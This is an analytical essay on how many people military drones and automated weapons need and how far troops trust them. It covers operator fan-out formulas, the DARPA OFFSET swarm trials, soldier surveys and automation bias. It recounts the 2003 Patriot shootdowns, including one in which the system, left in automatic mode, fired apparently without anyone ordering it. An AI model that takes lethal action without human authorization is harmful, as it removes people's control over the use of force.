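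Software that coordinates several drones can reduce the number of people needed per drone. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a Ukrainian unit using software from a local company, Swarmer, to fly one reconnaissance drone and two bombers together. The drones determined between them when each bomber should strike. An officer said the job took three people, a planner, an operator and a navigator, and would have taken nine without the software. That two-thirds reduction is a satisfied user's estimate, and it still leaves one person for every drone. Far fewer people would be needed per drone if the same three could manage eight, the most the unit had flown together.

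Even very ambitious operations have used one pilot per drone. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and attacked several bomber bases. President Zelensky said the operation used a corresponding number of operators.

### How many machines can one person handle?

Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can handle at once without performance falling. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived a formula for it in 2003 from the share of an operator's time that one robot takes up. Suppose a robot works acceptably for a time *NT* (neglect time) before it needs help, and helping it takes a time *IT* (interaction time). It then occupies *IT*/(*IT* + *NT*) of the operator's time. A robot that takes up a sixth of someone's time leaves room for five more, so fan-out is that fraction turned upside down:

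*FO* = (*NT* + *IT*)/*IT* = *NT*/*IT* + 1

If a drone can fly unattended for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one operator can handle 10/2 + 1 = 6 drones. A force with 60 drones in the air needs 10 operators on duty. Keeping 10 on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 1,680 hours of work, or 42 operators at 40 hours each, not counting the people who repair the drones.

A drone flown by hand the whole way has a neglect time of roughly zero, so its fan-out is one, as in the Ukrainian teams. At the other extreme, a single computer can run a light show with thousands of drones because they follow fixed routes and nobody is trying to shoot them down. The formula's result applies only to a particular task and place, so a drone that can fly alone for 10 minutes on a test range may manage only one minute under jamming. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that designers can lengthen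 neglect time by making a robot slower, which also makes it take longer to arrive.

The formula is optimistic because it assumes that an operator attends to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting, *WT*:

*FO* = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1

A vehicle has to wait if the operator is already helping another one, because people solve complicated problems one at a time. It also waits if the operator hasn't noticed that it is in trouble, which can happen when he is overloaded or bored. In the example, an average wait of 2 minutes cuts fan-out from 6 to 3.5, so in practice one operator can handle three drones.

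Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect in a simulation where each operator supervised four drones attacking air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves. Operators changed the plans when threats moved and, in some versions, armed and fired the weapons. Including waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators failed to notice problems. Even when the system was highly automated and operators stepped in only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36 per cent. Better automation shortened the queues, but operators still had to notice problems.

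The operator's workload is another reason to plan for fewer than six drones. Each drone in the example takes 2 minutes of attention in every 12, so six keep the operator busy without a pause. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Four drones take up 67 per cent of the operator's time and five take up 83 per cent, so a careful planner would assign no more than four.

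Forty hours a week also overstates the time a pilot can spend in the seat, because holidays, illness, training and briefings take up some of it. The Air Force's optimum is ten pilots for one continuously occupied seat, well over twice the 4.2 obtained by dividing the 168 hours in a week by 40. The following table applies both staffing rules to the 60 drones.

| Assumption | Drones per operator | Desks for 60 drones | Operators at 40 hours a week | Operators at ten per desk |
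|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 6 | 10 | 42 | 100 |
| Operator busy at most 70% of the time | 4 | 15 | 63 | 150 |
| Two-minute wait each time | 3 | 20 | 84 | 200 |

The same drones therefore need anywhere from 42 to 200 operators, depending on assumptions that a brochure is unlikely to mention.

Requiring human approval of attacks also increases the number of operators needed. If an operator must spend 2 extra minutes checking a possible target each time a drone needs attention, *IT* doubles to 4 minutes and fan-out drops to 3.5, even with no waiting. Removing that check would cut the number of desks from 20 to 10. A force that is short of operators therefore has a practical reason to stop asking for their approval, apart from any wish to avoid refusals.

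The number of people a force needs also depends partly on how willing operators are to leave the machines alone. Olsen and Goodrich observed that people who don't trust a robot step in much sooner than they need to. If they intervene after 5 minutes when the drone could have run alone for 10, fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5.

### One commander, a hundred robots

The best field evidence for a high fan-out comes from OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency for advanced technology. OFFSET tested swarms of small drones and ground robots in mock towns on American military bases. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) states in its introduction that one person can.

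In the programme's last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one commander at a time sat in a concrete building wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. The swarm had to search buildings, find an important target and secure it. Printed markers and radio beacons represented civilians, enemies and bombs. On the main data-collection days, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

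The team wrote a plan before each mission, and the commander released it in stages. He could also order a group to search a building or surround an area, and the software could pick suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles found their own routes, so nobody had to steer a hundred of them. Adams compared the job to that of an American football quarterback choosing plays, according to Oregon State University. Controlling the vehicles this way let OFFSET go far beyond the handful that the fan-out formula tends to predict. The formula assumes that each vehicle needs separate attention. If an operator can supervise six groups, and the 15 drones in each group coordinate among themselves, he is supervising 90 drones.

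Adams and colleagues measured workload with sensors strapped to the commanders, which recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. A microphone picked up their speech and a meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, an algorithm used these readings to estimate total workload on a scale where 60 or more counted as overload. Only 3.2 per cent of the 12,181 estimates reached that level, which amounts to about half an hour out of seventeen hours.

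The researchers could not measure visual workload, which is presumably a big part of commanding a swarm through a visual display, because an eye tracker wouldn't fit under the headset. They used an average value from a model of a different task instead. The noise meter also kept failing. The 3.2 per cent figure is therefore rough, and the missions the commanders completed are stronger evidence.

The exercise had only two commanders, and both had helped to develop the system. They had worked on it for four years and used the interface for several hours every week. A conscript with six weeks' training would probably do worse. The exercise also relied on a mobile data network that a capable enemy would try to jam.

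Besides its one commander, the swarm needed team members to lay out the vehicles before each shift, run the software that passed on orders, watch for accidents and change batteries. When the simulated enemy disabled drones too quickly, somebody had to walk through the launch area with a device to revive them. The drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery. Keeping 70 of them in the air on 15-minute batteries would take 280 battery changes an hour. Doubling the swarm might add little to the commander's work, but it would double the number of battery changes.

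Armies now claim to operate larger swarms. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a test in which it said one soldier supervised more than 200 drones. OFFSET makes it believable that one soldier could give orders to that many drones, but it gives no reason to think that one soldier could also prepare, launch and recover them.

### A ship with too few sailors

The US Navy has already tried cutting a ship's crew drastically and found that people still had to do much of the work. The Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship for coastal waters, carries interchangeable packages of weapons, sensors and uncrewed vehicles. The Navy planned a core crew of 40, plus 15 to 20 people for the package. With the helicopter detachment, the planned total was 78, according to *Littoral Combat Ship*, a 2010 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. That total is the fairest one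 to compare with the crews of a frigate, which had about 170 sailors, and a destroyer, which had about 250.

The small crew depended on moving work off the ship. Contractors would fly in to do most of the routine maintenance, and staff ashore would handle the administration. In 2013 the Navy sent the first ship, USS *Freedom*, to Singapore for ten months to find out whether this worked.

The plan to run the Littoral Combat Ship with a small crew worked badly, as GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014) describes. The Navy had raised the core crew to 50 for the voyage, but sailors still averaged about six hours of sleep a day against a Navy standard of eight. They got through their work with help from the weapons-package crew and contractors on board, help that the plan had not allowed for. Some sailors had to finish their training at sea. The rigid schedule of contractor maintenance limited how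 far the ship could go.

The standard core crew became 50. The number of support personnel ashore rose much more, from 271 in the Navy's 2011 estimate to 862. GAO calculated that each ship's annual cost over its lifetime was approaching, and might exceed, that of larger ships with bigger crews. The Defense Department objected that the costs of such different ships were not comparable, and GAO itself called the estimates uncertain. First voyages also tend to involve more breakdowns than later ones. But the staffing numbers don't depend on the cost comparison, and they rose as the Navy learned how much work the ship required.

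The Navy later decided to return some of the contractors' maintenance work to its own personnel but had difficulty doing so, GAO reported in 2022. Sailors and contractors consent to their work on different terms, because a sailor who refuses to repair an engine can face a court martial, while a contractor's mechanic can resign. By taking sailors off the ship, the Navy came to rely less on military obedience and more on companies and their employees.

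The planners of the Littoral Combat Ship counted the people aboard and underestimated the work that would shift elsewhere. Planners could easily make the same mistake with drones, although the ship was not an autonomous weapon and newer machines may well need less attention than its engines did. A very small crew also has little spare capacity. One sick sailor is 2.5 per cent of a crew of 40, compared with 0.4 per cent of a crew of 250.

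### Will better autonomy shrink the support staff too?

The political scientist Jon Lindsay thinks militaries that adopt AI will depend on people more. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, he argues that machine learning automates prediction, meaning filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. Predictions need data, and acting on them takes judgment about what matters. A weather forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet. As prediction gets easier, organisations use more of it, and good data and judgment become more valuable.

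Companies can work on stable problems with plenty of past examples and a clear goal. In war, there are few past examples, opponents deliberately change their behaviour, and even people on the same side disagree about the aims. Lindsay concludes that military AI will need constant human work to collect data, adjust software, settle disputes between agencies and decide when to switch a system off. An enemy can add to this work by corrupting the data or fighting in ways the data doesn't cover.

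He takes much of his evidence from an older argument over missile defence. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative because he believed nobody could make its software trustworthy. Parnas observed that military software became reliable only through repairs in the field. The armed forces flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam people left debugging notes on the walls of trucks carrying computers. A missile attack lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

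*Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, by the roboticists Arkin and Sukhatme (2015), lists as a military advantage of autonomy that one person may do the work of many. This would reduce the number of soldiers an operation needs and help governments avoid conscription. The short paper gives no staffing figures, so it is better read as a hope than as evidence that autonomy reduces staffing.

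Lindsay's reasoning supports part of their case. He expects automation to work best in the most bureaucratic parts of a military, such as logistics, administration, personnel and intelligence analysis, where procedures are standard and records are plentiful. These areas make up a large part of the support staff. More than half the people behind a Global Hawk patrol were imagery analysts, and machine learning is good at recognising objects in pictures. Lindsay also wrote when ChatGPT was new, and AI systems have since become much better at repairing software, one of the jobs he expected to keep people busy.

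Some military tasks can now be done with fewer people. The Reaper once needed aircrews at every base it flew from to launch and land it, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that upgrades have added automatic take-off. The Air Force is also training mechanics in one another's specialities so that it can send fewer of them abroad. The reduction was larger in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that about twenty of its soldiers, using the Maven targeting software, could match the output of a targeting cell that had employed some 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. The Corps achieved this in exercises, and the twenty do not include the company engineers who maintain Maven. Even if there were several hundred engineers, the reduction would still be large.

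Autonomy can also remove the need for practice. Fighter pilots have to fly constantly to keep their skills, which wears out aircraft and creates work for mechanics. In 2025 the US Air Force said that its first unit of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet-powered drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, would need substantially fewer airmen than units with a similar number of other aircraft, because the drones could stay ready without flying many sorties a day. The reasoning is sensible, but the forecast comes from the service that is buying the aircraft, and the Navy also made confident forecasts of smaller crews for the Littoral Combat Ship.

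Lindsay is probably wrong if he means that each task will need more people, because the evidence from Maven, Swarmer and the Reaper's automatic take-off suggests that each will need fewer. He could still be right about whole armed forces, because a military that needs fewer people per machine can buy more machines. If the staff behind a Reaper patrol fell from 170 to 85 and the Air Force then flew 120 patrols a day instead of 60, it would still need the same 10,200 people.

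## Do troops cooperate with automated weapons?

Automated weapons still need some personnel, who can defeat the weapons' purpose by trusting them too little or too much. Since about 2017, researchers have questioned several thousand soldiers and officer cadets about working with such weapons, mostly in the United States, Australia and Israel. Most said they would do so under certain conditions, chiefly that the weapon is accurate and a person keeps some control over firing. Very few researchers have observed soldiers using real automated weapons.

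### What soldiers say they would accept

In early 2019, Galliott and Wyatt surveyed more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy for *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020). They asked whether respondents would deploy on a combat mission in a team with robots at four levels of independence. At the first level, an operator controlled every function. At the second, the robot performed some preprogrammed functions alone. At the third, it could make preprogrammed decisions to use force within set areas. The fourth was a fully autonomous weapon.

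About 3 per cent of the cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy at the first level, and 6 per cent at the second. At the third level, 51.7 per cent were willing or somewhat willing, about 17 per cent were unsure, and nearly a third were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. Galliott and Wyatt call the third-level robot semi-autonomous, but if no operator picks the target, it would count as autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. In that case, a narrow majority of the cadets may already have accepted one type of autonomous weapon.

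Galliott and Wyatt write that a majority would not deploy at the fourth level, and in their conclusion they call it "a significant majority". Their figures don't support either claim. The share unwilling or somewhat unwilling was 41.9 per cent in the Navy, 48.2 per cent in the Army and 50 per cent in the Air Force, so the overall share can't be more than 50 per cent. Weighting each service by its share of the sample gives about 47 per cent. The paper includes the unsure when it reports that "almost 52 percent" of Army cadets were uncomfortable at the third level. Counting the unsure as unwilling at the fourth level might also produce a majority, but officers who are unsure will probably deploy if ordered to.

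The cadets worried most about accurate targeting, which more than 86 per cent rated as an important concern, and safety, which 83 per cent did, compared with 59.4 per cent for accountability. Between 83 and 89 per cent thought it important that the systems could reduce harm to their own forces, allies and civilians, but only 26.5 per cent cared much about saving money. In *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, which also analyses a survey at the academy, Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka conclude that the cadets are open to working with autonomous systems under the right conditions.

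Paul Lushenko, a US Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the Army War College, studied what those conditions might be for more senior officers. In October 2023 he surveyed nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, the pool from which the United States draws its generals and admirals. Each read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Software randomly varied nine features, including the technology's accuracy, its purpose and the number of civilians it killed, so a consistent difference in trust between descriptions with and without a feature is probably due to that feature.

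*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. Trust averaged 0.68 for technologies that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Maximum precision raised trust to 0.70, compared with 0.59 for moderate precision. Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, lowering trust to 0.47 in the scenarios with the most deaths. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when American or international rules governed its use. Their trust did not measurably depend on whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology.

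Even the fully autonomous technologies scored slightly above neutral, although Lushenko stresses the officers' scepticism. Autonomy made a difference of 0.09, which is only about a third of a point on the original five-point scale. These officers would evidently prefer a person to be involved, but most of them seem unlikely to refuse an order.

Lushenko repeated the experiment in November 2023 with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, he reports that the cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with AI that misidentified targets more often, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. That may be because they grew up with computers or because they have never had to explain a mistaken strike. If inexperience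 is the reason, they may become less tolerant of errors as they serve. Neither sample was representative of the US military.

Soldiers can distrust a machine even when a person is flying it. Macdonald and Schneider surveyed American troops who direct air strikes near friendly soldiers, and reported in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018) that these controllers preferred crewed aircraft to remotely operated ones when troops on the ground were under fire. One reason was the "soda straw" problem. As the think tank CNAS (2018) summarised it in a reply, a drone pilot sees sharp video of a small area but lacks the wide view from a cockpit. CNAS thought better drones would solve much of this.

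Other critics thought the survey was already out of date. One reply in War on the Rocks cited the endless demand for Predator and Reaper support during the 2017 battle for Raqqa, Syria, when other aircraft were available. Another reply there objected that none of the interviewees Macdonald and Schneider quoted had mentioned any experience with drones. The demand at Raqqa is decent evidence that troops wanted drones overhead, but not that they would have chosen one over a crewed aircraft in an emergency.

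The US Army has also asked soldiers directly about lethal autonomous weapons. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports on questionnaires collected at field exercises and online between December 2023 and September 2024. In the main questionnaire, 88 people gave free-text answers ranging from never using such a weapon to letting AI identify, target and attack by itself. They were more comfortable with AI for surveillance and detection. The soldiers expected the weapons to make them more lethal and more likely to survive, but did not consider the weapons teammates.

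Many soldiers wanted at least 90 per cent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100 per cent for friendly troops and civilians. But when the researchers asked 22 soldiers how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its output, the average answer was 70 to 80 per cent. At that level, an AI whose stated confidence was accurate would be wrong 20 to 30 per cent of the time. The samples are small and the questions differ, but the gap suggests that many soldiers haven't decided how many errors they would accept.

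### What distrust costs

Galliott and Wyatt argue that if a platoon commander doesn't trust a robot, the soldiers are unlikely to trust it either, and the unit will probably ignore it, use it as little as possible or leave it behind, regardless of doctrine. They inferred this from what cadets told them and had not observed it.

In 2007 the US Army sent three SWORDS robots to Iraq. These were small tracked vehicles that each carried a remotely operated machine gun. Commanders reportedly kept them in fixed positions behind sandbags, where a machine gun on a tripod could have done much the same job. By the following year the robots had not fired a shot in combat.

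Troops sometimes have good reason not to use a machine. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that soldiers from Ukraine's security service had stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 because the drones crashed and missed their targets. If the soldiers were right about the drones, their decision doesn't count as disuse. A headquarters far from the front may struggle to tell whether its troops are prejudiced against a machine or know something about it that headquarters doesn't.

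Most distrust is probably less visible than abandonment. Wary operators step in more often than they need to, and Lushenko notes that distrust can delay the approval of targets. Suppose software proposes 60 targets an hour and an officer needs five minutes to check each one. The unit then needs five officers to keep up. If its commander distrusts the software and wants a second officer to repeat every check, the unit needs ten officers or has to attack half as many targets.

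Ground robots can create similar work. The soldiers in the Army's survey said that someone would have to stay close to autonomous weapons and be more vigilant than usual to make sure they were working correctly. A platoon still needs the same number of people if a robot replaces one rifleman but requires another to watch it.

Two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel provide the best evidence that distrust affects decisions about strikes. The experiments, published as *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a close replica of AI software used in military targeting. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from the software. The difference was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.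 More detailed information removed this difference, and the researchers found no evidence of overreliance.

According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also led officers to evaluate the software's advice more thoughtfully. That is encouraging if the explanations are sound, but it also means a commander may be able to get more strikes approved by changing what the software shows officers, which is much easier than replacing them. Whether the officers' original reluctance was a problem depends on how good the software is, since some of the strikes they turned down may have been bad ones.

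Ignoring a machine that is right can be disastrous. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. In the US Navy inquiry's account, the computer also had better information than the captain acted on, but the details differ slightly. The system's recordings showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them and transmitting a military one.

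### Trusting the machine too much

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado that was returning to base. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew received no working identification signal from the aircraft. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats and given them little practice at spotting false alarms.

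On 2 April another battery's software misidentified an American F/A-18 as an incoming ballistic missile. Crews had begun keeping their launchers on standby to prevent another accident. According to Paul Scharre's reconstruction in *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers brought to readiness as a precaution. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, though apparently nobody had ordered it to fire.

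The Patriot crews faced far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that the Patriots had engaged and about 41,000 coalition sorties. If the software had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and a crew that believed every alarm would have been wrong nearly a third of the time. The board wanted operators to have more control. But a crew under attack by dozens of missiles might not have time to use it, which is why the system was automated in the first place.

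Psychologists call this kind of overreliance automation bias. Kahn and colleagues tested for it in May 2025 among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet saw pictures of aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and had to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or enemy. In most rounds the cadet then received a second opinion, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers chose at random whether this advice was right. For comparison they used 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all of whom were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

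In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the public. These percentages include rounds where the advice was right. Counting only rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

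Cadets also changed their answer more often when the researchers described the source of advice as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The public hardly distinguished between the two. Neither group reacted very differently to AI and human advice.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against 52 per cent for the public. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the public had good reason to take advice. The gap in judgement remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the groups also differed in nationality and in the year they took the test. The cadets volunteered in return for a small amount of course credit.

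The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This result looks much less reliable. The researchers say they selected cases where the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions included AI advice, so there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. In those rounds, a cadet who was right the first time and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The result on overreliance doesn't have this problem, because it counts only people who changed their answers.

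Neither the West Point nor the Israeli experiment put officers under pressure to approve a certain number of targets. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza had taken as little as 20 seconds to approve targeting a person identified by an AI system called Lavender. According to a passage from *Black Box Warfare* that a commenter quoted on Schneier on Security, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign. Approving 37,000 targets would take one person about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

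Kahn and colleagues think the report that officers had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. They attribute the army's use of Lavender to the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the officers were following policy, and better training in questioning an AI would not have changed much. An officer with 20 seconds per target can't check each target properly even if he completely distrusts the software.

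Slow human checking has also limited how many targets armies attack. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human staff that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. The law permits armies to attack lawful targets but doesn't require it, and armies have often spared some because they couldn't process them all. If officers trust the software enough to approve targets as fast as it produces them, that limit disappears, even if every target is lawful.

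### Do these answers predict what troops do under orders?

Stated willingness is probably a poor predictor of open refusal. Respondents in these surveys didn't risk a promotion or imprisonment by saying no. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve weapons they don't trust. Twenty-seven of the Australian cadets said they were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy even with a robot that a person fully controlled. Galliott and Wyatt doubt that those cadets would refuse to serve in a unit with remotely operated gun turrets, which the Australian forces already use.

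Research on civilians also suggests caution in predicting behaviour from intentions. In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had changed what people intended to do. On average, intentions changed by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and the resulting change in behaviour was a little over half as large. Soldiers under orders have less freedom to act on their intentions than most of the people in those experiments, so the link between intention and behaviour may well be weaker for them.

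In the West Point experiment, Kahn and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how far participants said they trusted AI in general and whether they followed its wrong advice. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, yet they changed their answers about as often for an AI as for a human analyst.

Surveys may be more useful for predicting quieter non-cooperation, such as making repeated checks or leaving a robot in the truck, because superiors find it harder to punish, but researchers need to observe soldiers working with machines to confirm this. During the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven software extensively to speed up targeting and attacked thousands of targets in a short time. The staff evidently worked with the software, but those reports don't show how often they overruled it or whether they should have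 overruled it more often.

The US Army has started to measure how much soldiers trust automated weapons before and after using them. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes work with 114 soldiers in war games, simulations, field exercises and live fire. At one event, 18 soldiers trained with armed drones until all three had broken. At another, a four-legged robot with a gun malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers managed to adjust its sights and complete a round of practice. These soldiers had good reason to trust the machines less afterwards, but it isn't yet known whether the exercises changed anyone's trust. The researchers were still analysing the answers in 2025, and had found that their questionnaire might not measure trust clearly.

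No published survey appears to track how Ukrainian soldiers' trust in autonomous weapons has changed during the war. Their behaviour shows that they are eager for drones. Units raise money to buy them, and since 2025 have been able to use the points they earn from confirmed strikes to get equipment of their choice from a government-run online market. But a pilot still chooses the target for nearly all of these drones, and the units are desperately short of infantry. Their enthusiasm shows that troops will readily adopt machines that work and keep them alive, but it is little evidence of whether they would trust a machine to choose whom to kill.

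## Are people more willing to operate machines than to fight in person?

Ukrainian volunteers can choose between flying drones and fighting in the infantry, and their survival may depend on the choice. Their choices are therefore better evidence of willingness than survey answers.

### What Ukrainian volunteers choose

Since February 2024, Ukraine has run recruitment centres where volunteers choose a post before they join. By April 2025, 16 per cent of candidates who had received posts had chosen drones, just ahead of driving (15 per cent) and marksmanship (14 per cent), according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The most in-demand vacancies in Ukrainian Army Recruitment Centers include UAV-related roles*. In January and February 2026, the share choosing drones was about 33 per cent, according to RazomUA's *A Third of Recruits Opt for Drones*. Melnychenko's *UAV operators, drivers,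 and electronic warfare specialists* lists drivers, electronic warfare specialists, unit commanders and technicians as the next most popular choices, which leaves ordinary infantry posts outside the top five.

Only 10 per cent of new personnel join through the centres, according to ArmyInform's *Every fifth candidate in recruitment centers is a woman* (2026), so people who chose drones there make up about 3 per cent of the intake. Their choices also depend on the posts on offer, and brigades advertise a great many for drone crews. Some of those who chose drones might otherwise have joined the infantry, so they would not be additional recruits. Women are the most likely to be additional recruits, since Ukraine doesn't generally conscript them. According to 112.ua, a spokeswoman for one centre told the military radio programme Army FM that women showed the most interest in drone posts, which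 are reputed to be less physically exhausting than the infantry.

The contract terms offered in 2026 are better evidence of how hard each post is to fill. The 1st Recruitment Center of the Ground Forces of Ukraine advertises 14-month contracts for infantry and assault troops at up to 460,000 hryvnias a month (about $10,000). Drone pilots get 24-month contracts at 30,000 to 120,000 hryvnias a month. At the top rates, an infantryman earns nearly four times as much each month as a drone pilot and can leave ten months sooner. The government would be unlikely to pay so much more if enough people wanted to be infantrymen. Wilk (2026) reports in *Ukrainian Armed Forces pin hopes on foreign recruits* that the government also wants foreigners to fill 30 to 50 per cent of assault and infantry posts, up from 5 to 10 per cent.

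Drones have not solved the problem of getting young people to enlist. In February 2025 Ukraine offered people aged 18 to 24, who are too young to be drafted, a bonus of 1 million hryvnias for signing up for a year. In July it added a contract for drone operators with the same bonus but a two-year term, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Shmyhal announces expansion of Contract 18–24 program to include drone operators* describes. Drone recruits therefore get half as much per year of service, yet the recruitment centre's spokeswoman said the contract had increased demand for drone posts among young candidates.

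Few applicants joined. The scheme drew more than 10,000 applications in its first week, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Over 10,000 applications to join military submitted by young recruits*, but only about 500 people had joined by December, as Euromaidan Press' *She made sushi last year—now she flies combat drones for Ukraine’s army* (2026) reports. United24 Media's *Inside the lives of Ukraine’s youngest soldiers choosing to serve* attributes the shortfall to fear, bureaucratic delays and parents who pushed their children towards safer paths. The government also made the scheme less attractive in August 2025 by allowing all men aged 18 to 22 to travel abroad, a benefit the scheme had offered after a year's service.

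Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of about 15,000 people, have had a similar gap between posts and applicants. Their commander, Robert Brovdi, opened another 15,000 posts, half of which required no military experience, according to UNN's *Unmanned Systems Forces open recruitment*. The website Aeronaut counted more than 3,000 applications soon after recruitment opened. In the recruitment centres' first year, 41,296 people applied and about 8,500 began enlisting, according to Ukrinform's *Over 1,800 citizens applied to recruitment centers over past week* (2025). At that rate, about 600 of 3,000 applicants would begin enlisting.

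### Drone crews as targets

Most drone pilots in Ukraine work within range of enemy weapons. Both armies trace the crews' radio signals and attack their positions, and Russia's Rubikon unit, formed in 2024, specialises in hunting them. Neither army publishes casualty rates by speciality, but the Ukrainian recruitment centre calls infantry work the highest-risk kind. It pays drone pilots more the closer they serve to the front. Drone posts may become somewhat less appealing if armies get better at hunting the crews.

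Volunteers also have to believe they will stay in drone units. The Unmanned Systems Forces guarantee recruits the role agreed at their interview. Russia's similar offer looks less dependable. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia recruits drone operators but sends them to infantry, ISW says* reports a warning from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, that some recruits who sign one-year contracts for drone units may end up in ordinary ground units. Recruits also can't count on leaving after a year, because Russia has in practice stopped releasing contract soldiers when their terms expire.

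Russia plans to expand its drone forces from 80,000 to 165,000 people by the end of 2026, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, says in UNN's *Russia plans to double the number of drone units*. Recruiters have focused on students and people with technical skills, and the Long War Journal's *Russian military launches recruitment drive for drone units* (2026) notes that they put more weight than usual on the quality of candidates. That could mean they have plenty of applicants to choose from, or just that the work is difficult.

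Some of the students may already be among the missing. In 2024, 8.5 per cent of requests to a Ukrainian project that traces missing Russian soldiers were for people under 25. The share rose to 13 per cent in 2025 and more than 15 per cent in 2026, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian project says every seventh search request for missing Russian soldier* (2026). The project expects drone recruitment to push it higher. But the requests don't identify which of the missing served in drone units, and an earlier spike, in August 2024, came from conscripts caught up in Ukraine's attack on Kursk.

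### American crews, out of danger but short of sleep

Most crews of American Reaper drones work in the United States, so they show how people feel about the work when it carries almost no physical danger. Losses in the 2026 war with Iran cut the fleet to about 135 aircraft, but the Air Force still kept up 56 round-the-clock patrols, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force MQ-9 fleet drops to 135 aircraft after Iran combat losses* (2026). An infantry force with comparable losses would have needed many new recruits.

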